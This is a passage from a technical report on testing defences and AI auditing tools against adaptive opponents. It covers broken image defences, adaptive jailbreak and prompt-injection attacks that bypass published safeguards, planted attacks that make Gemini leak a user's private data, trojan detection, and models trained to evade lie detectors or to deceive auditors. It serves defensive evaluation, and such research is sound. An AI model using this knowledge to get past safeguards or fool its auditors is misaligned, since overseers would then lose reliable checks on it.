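| Uses those detectors alone to classify | 55% | 37% |

A defence can be useless even if a new attack does not reduce its accuracy to zero. The model behind the blending defence has an accuracy of 42.5% without any blending, so nearly all of the defence's apparent benefit came from a weak test.

The weaknesses in the tests were often simple. The developers who trained networks to disagree had stopped several attacks after only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps lowered it to 10%, three repeats lowered it to 7%, and a different kind of attack lowered it to 0%. The developers had tried many attacks, but three of them were nearly identical, so if one failed the others probably would too. For another defence, Tramèr and colleagues traced much of the problem to an operation missing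 from its developers' version of a standard attack.

A flawed adaptive attack made the defence with a detector for each class look much better than it was. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that the defence would survive, because its developers seemed to have done everything right. The developers' attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to satisfy the detectors for every wrong class. An attacker needs to satisfy only the detector for the class that the classifier has chosen, so the attack wasted much of its permitted change to the image on the others.

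Three of the thirteen defences also made adversarial training less effective when combined with it. The developers had trained these models on images from weak attacks, so the models learned to resist only those attacks.

Thirteen failures out of thirteen do not prove that every such defence fails. Even if the thirteen were a random sample, the result would be consistent with up to 21% of such defences surviving, at 95% confidence, and Tramèr and colleagues chose them to illustrate different ideas. Nicholas Carlini also took part in all the re-evaluations described so far, so they aren't independent tests. But the evidence that these particular defences failed is strong, because the attackers released their code and the developers of twelve of the thirteen accepted that the attacks worked.

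### Protection against unfamiliar distortions

In most of these cases the attacker looked for a better way to make the same kind of change. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, changed the kind of distortion. Their study is therefore the closest parallel to holding out whole types of defect. They trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack and tested how well protection against one kind carried over to others.

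The ImageNet-UA benchmark averages a model's results on six attacks that the model's developers are not supposed to train on. The attacks are pixel changes of limited total size ($L_1$), elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG file, and artificial fog, snow and textured noise, all adjusted to mislead the classifier. A score of 100 on an attack means that the model does as well as the best models trained against that attack.

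The table shows results on a 100-class version of ImageNet for models trained on increasingly large $L_\infty$ changes, measured in steps out of 255.

| Largest change in training | Accuracy on normal images | Score on the $L_\infty$ attack | Average score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
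| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Training against one attack helped against all of them on average, up to a change of 4. From 4 to 16, the score on the familiar attack rose by another 17 points, while the average on the unseen ones fell by about 5. A developer who tested only the familiar attack would have chosen the model trained at 16, without learning that a model trained on smaller changes did better on average against the unseen attacks.

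The drop on unseen attacks seems more likely to have come from heavy $L_\infty$ training fitting the models to that one distortion than from their loss of accuracy on normal images. Models trained on $L_2$ changes lost about as much normal accuracy but kept their protection. Their average on the unseen attacks rose to 50.7 and was still 50.5 at the strongest setting, where normal accuracy was 68.3%.

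$L_2$ training also gave uneven protection, helping substantially against elastic warping, snow and textured noise but not against fog. Training on both $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ changes took twice the computing but raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and no attacks, raised a standard classifier's average from 13.2 to 23.2. That is far below the adversarially trained models, but accuracy on normal images did not fall.

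Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, put the problem in mathematical terms. Let $S(x)$ be the set of altered images that the developer expects from an original $x$, and let $T(x)$ be a larger set that includes all of them and others besides. The attacker picks the worst image available, so for any model $f$

$$\max_{x' \in T(x)} \ell(f(x'), y) \;\geq\; \max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(f(x'), y),$$

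where $\ell$ is the model's error. Against an attacker with more options than the developer foresaw, then, robustness can only be equal or worse. The inequality does not say how much worse, so only tests on new attacks can measure the gap. MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, runs such tests on 16 defended models with nine types of attack. Average results had improved over the years, but against its worst attack every model did worse than random guessing.

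### What survived, and why

Adversarial training is the main practical defence that held up. It chooses the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise the error on the worst permitted change to each training image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\right].$$

In practice, an attack with many gradient steps finds an approximate worst change $\delta$ for each image, and the model learns to label the changed image correctly. In the cat example, this training would move the boundary to 0.55. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for this method, and measured 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes limited to 0.031. They also could not reduce the accuracy claimed for a related method, but that was only about 15% with changes limited to half that size.

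Adversarial training probably survived because it used a strong attack from the start and left the gradients usable, so later attackers had less room for improvement. Training on known attacks can therefore work, as it did here, where the developer can define the whole range of permitted changes and search it thoroughly. But at 47% accuracy under attack, the network still gets more than half of all images wrong, while an ordinary network has 95% accuracy when nobody attacks it. The results on fog and warping also show that the protection does not reliably extend beyond the changes in the threat model.

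Certified defences avoid the problem of untried attacks by proving that no change below a certain size can alter the classifier's answer. In the cat example with the boundary at 0.55, the cat picture has a score of $0.55 - 0.40 = 0.15$. The score never changes faster than the brightness does, so no change smaller than 0.15 can turn the answer into "dog", whatever attack produces it. For real networks, the proofs are much harder and usually cover only small changes.

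Researchers have nevertheless found ways round certified defences. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites the Shadow Attack by Ghiasi and colleagues, which makes changes that exceed the certified limit but still look natural. The classifier then issues a certificate for the wrong label. The proof remains correct, but a small mathematical distance does not cover every change that a person would overlook.

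### Standard attack suites

Many of the failures came from developers testing their own defences with weak attacks, so an obvious remedy was to test every defence with the same strong attacks. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack for this purpose in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It combines four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, and has no settings for the developer to choose. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and all but one had lower accuracy than their developers had reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard from the same year, ranks defences by their accuracy against AutoAttack.

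A suite of attacks is stronger than its separate attacks because an image counts as safe only if every attack fails on it. If one attack fools a model on images 1 to 60 out of 100, and another fools it on images 41 to 100, the model's accuracy is 40% under each attack alone but 0% under the two together.

A standard attack suite such as AutoAttack is fixed before anyone designs the defence it will test. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied, and argued that each defence should be tested with an attack built for it. If developers keep whichever design scores best on AutoAttack, they will keep real improvements along with any features that only make its four attacks fail.

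A defence from 2024 shows how large the resulting error can be. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined predictions from several layers of a network and several noisy resolutions of each image. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, they reported an accuracy of about 48% under AutoAttack, higher than for any earlier defence. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* that the defence's randomness and its method of combining predictions hid the gradients. Their adaptive attack reduced the accuracy to 1%.

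This does not show that the developers tuned the defence to AutoAttack, since a design may confuse a fixed suite of attacks by accident. Either way, the leaderboard figure was wrong by 47 points. AutoAttack is still useful for rejecting weak defences with little compute, because a model that fails it is certainly vulnerable, but a model that passes needs closer testing.

### Automated attacks on published defences

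Designing a new attack for every defence takes expert time, which is one reason developers prefer a standard suite. AI agents may change that. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can break published defences on their own. They started with more than 600,000 papers, narrowed them to 211 clearly different defences with public code, and got the code from 46 papers to run. This gave 51 implementations, because some papers contain several defences and some defences exist in more than one version. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, which use ideas from the literature in code rewritten to be easy to analyse.

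The agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it must alter within a set limit. It succeeds if the defence's accuracy falls below half its normal level. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), the best combination of agents broke 87% of the teaching exercises but only 37% of the real implementations. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%.

An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 75% on the exercises, almost as high as Opus 4, but broke only 13% of the real implementations. The exercises therefore hid most of the difference between the two models. Planted defects may mislead testers in the same way if they are tidier than real ones.

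Carlini and colleagues also recorded where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running in a form it could attack, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13, and completed a full attack on 11. None of the models in this earlier test broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because they kept calling functions that version did not have. Many failures therefore came from old or untidy code and do not show that the defences were sound.

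These figures date from the first half of 2025. Agents have since become much better at software and security work, so a current one would probably break more of the 51 defences. Some of that success might come from memory, since attacks on several of the defences are public. Giving the 2025 models the relevant attack papers did not significantly improve their success rate, but newer models may make better use of such papers. A successful attack on the benchmark does not always refute the paper that proposed the defence, because the researchers simplified some defences and may have chosen poor settings.

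The agents' low cost matters as much as their success rate. In the earlier test, an attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, which is low enough that a developer could have an agent attack every new version. But an agent used this way becomes part of the development set, so the final test needs a different attacker.

Automation works well here partly because it is easy to check whether the classifier mislabels the altered image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that robustness to small image changes remains largely unsolved after a decade of work, even though the problem is clearly defined. They expect language models to be harder still, because researchers often cannot list the permitted attacks or agree on what counts as a harmful answer.

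## Testing a tool against an opponent who knows it

Testers can attack an auditing tool as thoroughly as researchers attacked the image defences. A static evaluation uses defects or attacks that people made before the tool was designed, or without considering the tool. In an adaptive evaluation, people who know how the finished tool works make new defects to defeat it.

### The procedure

An adaptive evaluation has five steps:

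1. The developers freeze the tool. They hand over one version with its prompts, layers, thresholds and, for an investigator agent, the exact language model it runs on.
2. The tester states the threat model: what the opponents know, what they may change, what feedback they get and what counts as a win.
3. A separate team with no stake in the tool's success makes new defects. It gets the tool's code and a copy to practise on.
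4. The tester runs the frozen tool once on the resulting models, mixed with clean ones.
5. If the developers then change the tool, they need a new round before making any claim about the new version.

The definition of a win needs the most care, because opponents could beat almost any tool by planting a defect so weak that it rarely appears. The tester should set a minimum rate at which the defect must appear. The opponents should also supply matching models without the defect.

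Luck can also make the tool look worse than it is, for example if opponents train 50 models and submit the ones their practice copy of the tool happened to miss. They should instead settle on a training recipe and use it to make new models for the final run. Google DeepMind took a similar precaution when it attacked its own Gemini models, developing its attacks on one set of invented conversations and scoring them on others (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). But it then reported whichever attack did best on the final conversations. With 500 conversations and fewer than 20 attacks, that could raise the reported score by up to about 4 points through luck, by the formula for picking the best of several variants.

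A person should check any attack that appears to succeed, because the language models that usually judge such tests can be fooled. For this reason, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) verified all their successful attacks by hand in *The Attacker Moves Second*.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) shows why a tool needs a new round of testing after every change. It describes successive rounds between a detector of secret AI training and an evader. In the fifth round, strategies based on knowledge of the detector evaded it up to 94% of the time. After the researchers trained the detector on those strategies, it caught all of them. But when they held some of the strategies out of training, it caught only 43–87% of those. The lower figures are the better guide to the next round because they measure performance on strategies the detector was not trained on.

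### How hard the opponents should try

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics chips can overcome it in 24 hours. But every real test has limited resources, so a tester can only report that a tool survived a certain amount of effort.

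Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much an attacker's effort matters. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one language model tries to make another break a rule, such as by revealing a password or accepting a paper on forged authority. The attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees how the defender answered earlier attempts, while the defender has no memory of earlier rounds. Three models each played both roles, in a total of 945 contests.

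| Defender | Attacks that succeed in the first round | Attacks that succeed within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

If the test had stopped after one round, all three models would have looked nearly perfect. The attackers' success rate was still rising at round 15, so even the higher figures reflect only what 15 rounds could reveal, and stronger attackers have come out since.

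The rise could occur even if the attackers learned nothing. If each round had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 rounds 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no history won none of 36. At least in those scenarios, success depended mostly on feedback, so a tester should give opponents the tool's output as well as many attempts.

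Replaying saved attacks is a poor substitute for testing against a live opponent. When the researchers replayed successful attacks, 67.2% of trials succeeded against the model the attacks had originally worked on, compared with 11.8% against the other two models. A benchmark built from attacks that worked on other models can therefore make a new target look several times safer than it is.

Results also depend on the details of the threat model. In another control, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender started each round fresh and 17 of 54 when it kept the whole conversation. Averages can also hide specific weaknesses. In follow-up contests, Claude Opus 4.6 gave up a protected password in 30 of 60 and never fell for forged authority, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave up the password in 3 of 60 and fell for forged authority in 26.

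Using several opponents probably helps. Three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, but they also had three times as many contests. One attacker given that many contests might have done as well.

A useful report on an auditing tool would give the opponents' hours, computing costs, number of practice models and knowledge of the tool, along with their success rate at several points in the work. Suppose three engineers who have read the tool's code try to hide defects from it. Their best method evades the tool 20% of the time after 50 hours, 35% after 100 and 60% after 200. The tester should publish all three figures and say that evasion was still rising at the end, because the first figure alone would make the tool look much stronger. If evasion had stayed at 20% from 50 hours to 200, that would be some reason to think these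 engineers had run out of ideas, although another team might have different ones.

### Twelve language-model safeguards

Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on twelve published safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original tests had used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose attack with modest resources, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. The methods for finding new attacks included automated searches, language models trained by trial and error to write attacks, and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

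| How the safeguard works | Safeguard | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds protective instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
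| Runs a hidden check | MELON | 95% |

The twelfth, Data Sentinel, also runs a hidden check, and the attack bypassed it every time. Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign, so the gap for these three is about 94 points.

The filters are the safeguards most like auditing tools, as the detectors were among the image defences. At least three of the four filters are small language models trained on examples of harmless text and known attacks. The automated attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which gave it a lot of information, but human contestants also got past the filters under the strictest conditions.

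An attack on MELON that ignored its design succeeded 76% of the time, and one that used full knowledge of the design succeeded 95% of the time. The difference suggests that knowing the design added 19 percentage points. Most of the failure therefore came from the strength of the search, and a tester who gave attackers the code but little time would have missed it.

These figures can't rank the safeguards, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different safeguards and chose whichever attack seemed most promising for each. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while hundreds of human contestants collectively succeeded every time. With that many contestants, the result does not show that a typical person beats the search.

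Several people worked on both the image re-evaluations and Google's report, so evidence from another group is useful. In *Self-Evolving Defense*, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026) tested Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 on an agent built on the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. On a fixed set of directly worded harmful requests, the filter cut the success rate from 25.9% to 2.8%. It cut the rate only from 50% to 39.9% against one attack that revises its prompts after each reply, and from 98% to 97.9% against another.

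Le and colleagues propose a safeguard that writes a new rule after every harmful failure. It held those two adaptive attacks to 7.8% and 17.8%, with little loss of ordinary usefulness on most tests. The result is promising, but these were existing attacks that learn from replies, and nobody had designed them around how this safeguard learns. A tester would also have to decide what it means to freeze a tool that changes as it runs. The sensible answer is to fix the starting memory and the updating procedure, let the tool learn during the test, and count the failures it learns from.

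### Google's attacks on Gemini

Google's report gives static and adaptive results for the same model. In its threat model, Gemini can read a user's email or calendar, and an attacker plants instructions in a message or event. The attack succeeds if Gemini sends the attacker the user's private data. The attacker does not know the data or the earlier conversation, so the same planted text has to work across many users.

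The researchers collected successful attacks on Gemini 2.0 and trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions like those in the attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on the old model to 18% on the new one. They then reran the attack methods against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often each method obtained a passport number. The training had included email tools but not the calendar.

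| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Retraining made Gemini harder to attack and almost eliminated one method's success. But the best fresh attack still worked about half the time on a familiar tool and nearly always on an unfamiliar one. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without the fresh attacks. The 1,799 prompts covered other tools and kinds of data, so the figures of 18% and 94.6% are not for exactly the same task. The tests also left out the extra protections around the released product.

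A simple defence held up better: adding a warning at the end of the prompt not to reveal private information. With the warning in place, the tree search succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in the calendar case, and 6.2% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share their information.

Static attacks, developed on the undefended model, sometimes worked better than adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues tried three attack methods on eight defences around Gemini 2.0, and the adaptive version did worse than the static one in eight of the 24 cases. In the other 16 it did at least as well. They suspect that some defences mislead the attacker's search without removing the weakness, as the image defences that hid their gradients did. A tester should run both kinds of attack and count the tool as beaten if either succeeds.

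### The Trojan Detection Challenge

In all these tests the attacker moved last. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition, let the detectors respond. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) describe the results in a paper of the same name.

In the primary round, some teams built detectors for image classifiers with hidden triggers, while others tried to build trojans that would escape detection. Each trojan team trained 200 small networks to recognise handwritten digits. The triggers had to work at least 97% of the time on average, so nobody could win with a trojan that barely functioned. The teams knew which standard detectors they had to evade, and the organisers trained one of these, MNTD, on the submitted networks.

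The best standard detector had an AUROC of 0.941 on ordinary trojans. On the winning teams' trojans, the highest AUROC was between 0.493 and 0.542, close to chance. A flaw in the scoring rewarded teams for pushing some detectors below 0.5, where reversing a detector's answers would reveal the trojans. MNTD, however, was no better than guessing even if its answers were reversed.

For the final round, the organisers used the second-placed team's method to make 1,000 new digit networks, half of them with trojans. Of the six detectors, Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS are standard, and the other three are competitors' entries.

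| Detector | AUROC on the final networks |
|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.603 |
| MNTD | 0.498 |
| ABS | 0.490 |
| Di Tang | 1.000 |
| IUB | 1.000 |
| Exness | 0.997 |

The perfect scores mean much more because the entrants had no labelled examples of these trojans to train on. *Tracks*, the Trojan Detection Challenge's description of its rounds, required them to reuse their detectors from the primary round unmodified. Mantas Mazeika, one of the organisers, confirmed in a forum post, *Final Round Dataset* (2022), that there was no training set, partly because the organisers wanted to see how the detectors handled an unfamiliar kind of trojan.

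The entrants did have three other advantages. First, they had received labelled networks in the primary round, some with trojans that the organisers had deliberately made hard to detect. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports 250 networks for each of the four image datasets, half with trojans. The trojans in the final round followed the same distribution of triggers and differed mainly in how the organisers had inserted them. Second, the Trojan Detection Challenge (2022) rules allowed entrants to compare all the unlabelled test networks with one another, such as by clustering them. Third, each team could make five scored submissions in the *Detection Track* (2022) before the round closed.

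The result therefore shows that a detector can carry over from one way of hiding a trojan to another, at least in small networks of the same design. An auditor with a single suspicious model might not do as well, because they would have no batch of 1,000 models to cluster. Few auditors of large language models will have even the 40 labelled models per architecture that Huster and colleagues required for most of their tests.

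The competition also shows how much a result depends on which side moved last. The trojan builders beat detectors they could study, then lost to new detectors when they could no longer change their trojans. If the entrants followed the instruction not to modify their detectors, they may have won simply because the trojan builders had never seen those detectors. A third round, in which the builders trained their trojans against the new detectors, might have reversed the result again. The AUROCs near 0.5 and of 1.0 each measure how one set of detectors performed against one set of trojans, not a lasting property of the trojans.

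### When nobody is hiding the defect

Nobody is trying to hide many of the defects that auditors look for. Shi and colleagues use a battery to explain the difference between safety and security. Safety concerns how often the battery fails in ordinary use, and security concerns how easily an attacker can make it fail remotely. A model that starts flattering users because of a mistake in its training data has a safety problem in this sense. For such defects, a tool's average success on held-out types of defect is the right measure, and an adaptive test would make the tool look worse than it is.

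But developers can optimize a model against a tool without meaning to. If a model fails its audit, they normally retrain it and audit it again. Suppose a model has 20 defects, the audit reliably finds 12, and the developers retrain the model until the audit finds nothing. The retraining may remove the 12 defects, or it may remove only the signs the audit detects.

| Effect of retraining on the 12 defects found | Defects left | Found by the same audit | Found by a new audit that detects 60% of any group |
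|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all 12 | 8 | 0 | About 5 |
| Removes 6 and hides 6 | 14 | 0 | About 8 |
| Hides all 12 | 20 | 0 | 12 |

The audit's success rate was 60% at the start, but in every row it is zero on the defects that remain. Its final report therefore cannot show whether a model has improved or has only learned to pass. A new audit can, provided that it does not miss the same defects. Rerunning the old audit would help only if it missed defects at random, which is unlikely because, as Fabien Roger points out, auditing methods tend to be all or nothing.

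### Throwing a model away instead of training against the test

How developers respond to a failed audit makes a large difference. The Alignment Forum essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* gives an example in which 90% of training methods produce a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims are not those its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, each trained by a different method, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. If the developers discard each model that fails and try another method until one passes, the model they keep has a 50% chance of being aligned.

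If developers instead penalize a model during training for failing the test, the essay puts the chance of getting an aligned model at about 10%, the same as with no test. It assumes that a small change can make a misaligned model pass, so training will find that change before it finds better aims. The essay concludes that a misalignment detector is useful for choosing between finished models but useless as a training target. It also notes that real developers do something in between, because they use earlier results to decide what to try next.

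A commenter objected that the methods may not succeed or fail independently, since alignment may turn out to be easy, with many methods working, or hard, with almost none. This matters a great deal. Take the extreme case, with a 10% chance that every method works and a 90% chance that none does. If the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But each failure is evidence that none of the methods works, and divides the odds by nine:

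$$\frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} = \left(\frac{1}{9}\right)^{n-1},$$

where $n$ is the number of models tested up to and including the first that passes. A pass on the second attempt leaves a 10% chance that the model is aligned, and a pass on the third leaves about 1%. Developers who keep trying will always get a pass eventually, whether or not any of their methods works. Reality is probably somewhere between this case and full independence, so an audit report should state how many earlier versions failed and what the developers changed after each failure.

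### What AI developers have found

Concern about this problem became public in 2025, when Anthropic released its Claude 4 models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist noted that Anthropic had run the same tests on many versions of a model during training and used the results to guide the training. If the company trains a model until it passes most of the tests and then releases it, the released model is bound to pass them. Anthropic had not stated this stopping rule; nostalgebraist inferred it from the process. Anthropic has since treated the issue as a risk in its own right, with a section in a risk report on "Goodharting", named after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it.

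Google's Gemini results come closest to a direct measurement. After the developers trained the model on attacks their own tests had found, those attacks mostly stopped working, but new ones often succeeded. If the developers had used the old attacks as the final test, they would have fixed much of what that test could detect but left most of the weakness in the calendar case. Anthropic's automated researchers had the same problem when they tuned on a single prompt-injection benchmark.

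Training a model against a lie detector can make it more honest or teach it to evade the detector, and *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports both outcomes. The researchers found that their detector responded mostly to whether a reply was true, but also partly to features that merely accompanied lying. The essay's figure of 10% therefore describes a test that is easy to evade, and a better detector could do more good in training. But developers could not tell from a pass on the same detector whether the model had become more honest or learned to evade it.

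A sufficiently capable model might also try to mislead its auditors. *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits with Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* found that deception tailored to particular auditing methods could lead both black-box and white-box audits to confident wrong answers.

### Giving the auditor the last move

The comparison with security therefore applies to some defects more than others, and the right test depends on where the pressure comes from.

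| Source of the defect | Pressure on the audit | Suitable test of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| An accident in training, with one audit at the end | None | Held-out types of defect |
| Developers retrain until the audit passes | Defects that the audit misses survive | Models retrained until they pass the tool, with the remaining defects known |
| Training penalises whatever the tool detects | Training can hide a defect instead of removing it | Model organisms trained directly against the tool |
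| A person plants a backdoor, or a model tries to deceive its auditors | Deliberate evasion | The full adaptive procedure |

Adaptive tests of auditing tools will be slower than those of language-model safeguards. Google's researchers needed less than $10 to create a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a program could check immediately whether private data had leaked. Someone attacking an auditing tool has to train a model, confirm that it still has the defect and then run a whole audit. A tester may therefore be able to test only a few dozen defects, which leaves wide margins of error.

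Auditors can also move last, which the makers of safeguards cannot. A company has to release a safeguard before attackers start work on it, whereas an auditor can wait until the model is finished and then test it with a tool that played no part in its training, as happened with the new detectors in the Trojan Detection Challenge. Developers can keep this advantage by deciding in advance which tools to use during training and reserving at least one for the end, preferably one that works in a different way. A published tool gives less protection, because a model may have learned about it from its training data. If the developers retrain the model because of what the reserved tool found, they need another unused tool for the next final audit.

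## Judging a claim that a tool is reliable

Suppose a developer claims that its new white-box auditing tool "finds 73% of hidden behaviours". The figure comes from AuditBench, where the investigator agent used the tool to audit each of the 56 models 16 times. A reviewer can learn a lot about this claim from some arithmetic and a few requests for data.

### What the 73% counts

The 73% is a share of 896 audits. If the developer treats those audits as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 70% to 76%, which looks very precise. But the claim is about behaviours, and the benchmark has only 14 of them. The rough interval is therefore

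$$0.73 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.73 \times 0.27}{14}},$$

or about 50% to 96%. This assumes that the tool finds each behaviour either always or never. If its success rates on the 14 behaviours vary less than that, with a standard deviation of 30 points, the interval narrows to about 57% to 89%. The reviewer should ask for all 14 rates, since the average alone doesn't show which interval is right.

The formula fails when a tool finds everything, because it then gives an interval of zero width. Suppose the developer also reports that the tool found 8 of 8 held-out types of defect. A tool with a true rate of $p$ does this with probability $p^8$, which is 5% when $p$ is 0.69. So the result shows only that the true rate is probably above 69% (a one-sided 95% bound). Raising this bound to 90% would take 29 successes out of 29. Both bounds assume that the tested types resemble those the tool will face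 in use, which is generous because researchers choose types that they can think of and know how to plant.

The reviewer should also check that the models really have the behaviours. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of AuditBench's smaller Qwen models under rules fixed in advance. Each model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its replies to prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the original Qwen model, with the 95% interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven models passed, and the method under test worked on all seven, which by the same calculation supports a true success rate above 65%.

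Screening out models that barely show the intended behaviour is fair to the tool, because nobody could find that behaviour. But the claim then covers only behaviours that appear readily, so a developer who screens should report how many models failed the screening. The Llama models behind AuditBench's main results may show their behaviours more reliably than the Qwen models.

Two tests can also use the same agent but different criteria for success. *Distill to Detect* (2026) ran AuditBench's investigator 30 times per model and counted a run as a success only if the final report named the exact hidden preference, such as a preference for owls. That criterion is strict, but the agent only had to look for a preference, which ruled out most of the behaviours an ordinary auditor would have to consider. A 73% success rate on that test would therefore not be comparable to 73% on AuditBench.

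### Requests to the developer

A reviewer should first request the log of variants. If the developer tried 20 similar versions on the 14 behaviours and reported the best, luck alone could have raised a true rate of 62% to a reported 73%.

A reader can next check the separate results behind the average. Suppose the tool scores 89% on the six behaviours used for tuning and 61% on the other eight. The average is 73%, but 61% is the better estimate for a new behaviour. Or suppose the tool scores 95% on models trained on documents and 51% on models trained on transcripts. The average describes neither group, and a buyer who doesn't know how a defect arose can't tell which rate to expect.

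The choice of baseline matters just as much. The new tool's 73% success rate is about double the 35.5% of AuditBench's default agent, which can only chat. But perplexity differencing, the simple baseline described earlier, also reached 73% without any access to activations. The new tool might still be useful if it finds different behaviours, so the reviewer should ask how many behaviours each method finds that the other misses. Two methods that each find 73% could together find nearly everything or no more than either does alone.

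Finally, the reviewer should ask whether anyone outside the team has tried to build a model with a defect that the finished tool misses. If nobody has, the developer should claim reliability only for defects that nobody tried to hide from this tool.

### Ten guesses

AuditBench's scoring makes 73% easier to reach than it sounds, because the agent can submit up to ten guesses and a single match counts as a full success. Sheshadri and colleagues tell the agent that someone has planted a behaviour in the model, and they repeatedly prompt it to keep looking even when it is certain it has found the answer. The agent may submit fewer than ten guesses, but they tell it to aim for close to ten and to include candidates it is less sure of. They do tell the judge to reject vague answers.

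These rules are reasonable for comparing tools, since every tool gets the same ten guesses. They are less suitable for measuring how far anyone can trust a report. If the agent makes ten guesses in each of 100 audits and succeeds in 73 of them, about 73 of its 1,000 guesses are right, and someone has to investigate all 1,000 to find them.

A developer can make the score more informative without extra effort by having the agent rank its guesses. One tool's first guess might be right 70% of the time and another's only 20%, yet both could score 73% when allowed ten guesses. The first tool would save an auditor far more work.

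The larger gap is that AuditBench has no clean models, so its scores don't measure how often the agent would accuse one. A tester who adds clean models and lets the agent report nothing also has to measure the success rate again, because the agent will now drop some weak guesses that would have been right. A developer who combines the 73% success rate from ten forced guesses with a low false-alarm rate from a more cautious agent hasn't shown that one tool achieves both.

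False alarms can be hard to avoid because a determined auditor can find something wrong with almost any model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent audited a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The agent used a simple letter-substitution cipher to ask for ways to destroy property, and got a harmful reply. The reply was real, but it was not evidence that anyone had trained the model to do harm. Some tools also produce false evidence. In AuditBench, models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have.

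### False alarms when defects are rare

Suppose that the tool, when free to report nothing, still catches 73% of defective models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. If 1 model in 100 has a defect of the relevant kind, then out of 10,000 models:

- 100 are defective, and the tool flags 73 of them.
- 9,900 are clean, and the tool flags 495 of them.

The tool flags 568 models, but only 73 of them, about 13%, are defective. A flag therefore raises the chance of a defect from 1% to 13%, which is enough to justify investigating a model but not to conclude that it is defective.

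The next table shows how the results change with the false-alarm rate, keeping the other two figures the same.

| Clean models wrongly flagged | Flagged models that are defective | Unflagged models that are defective |
|---|---|---|
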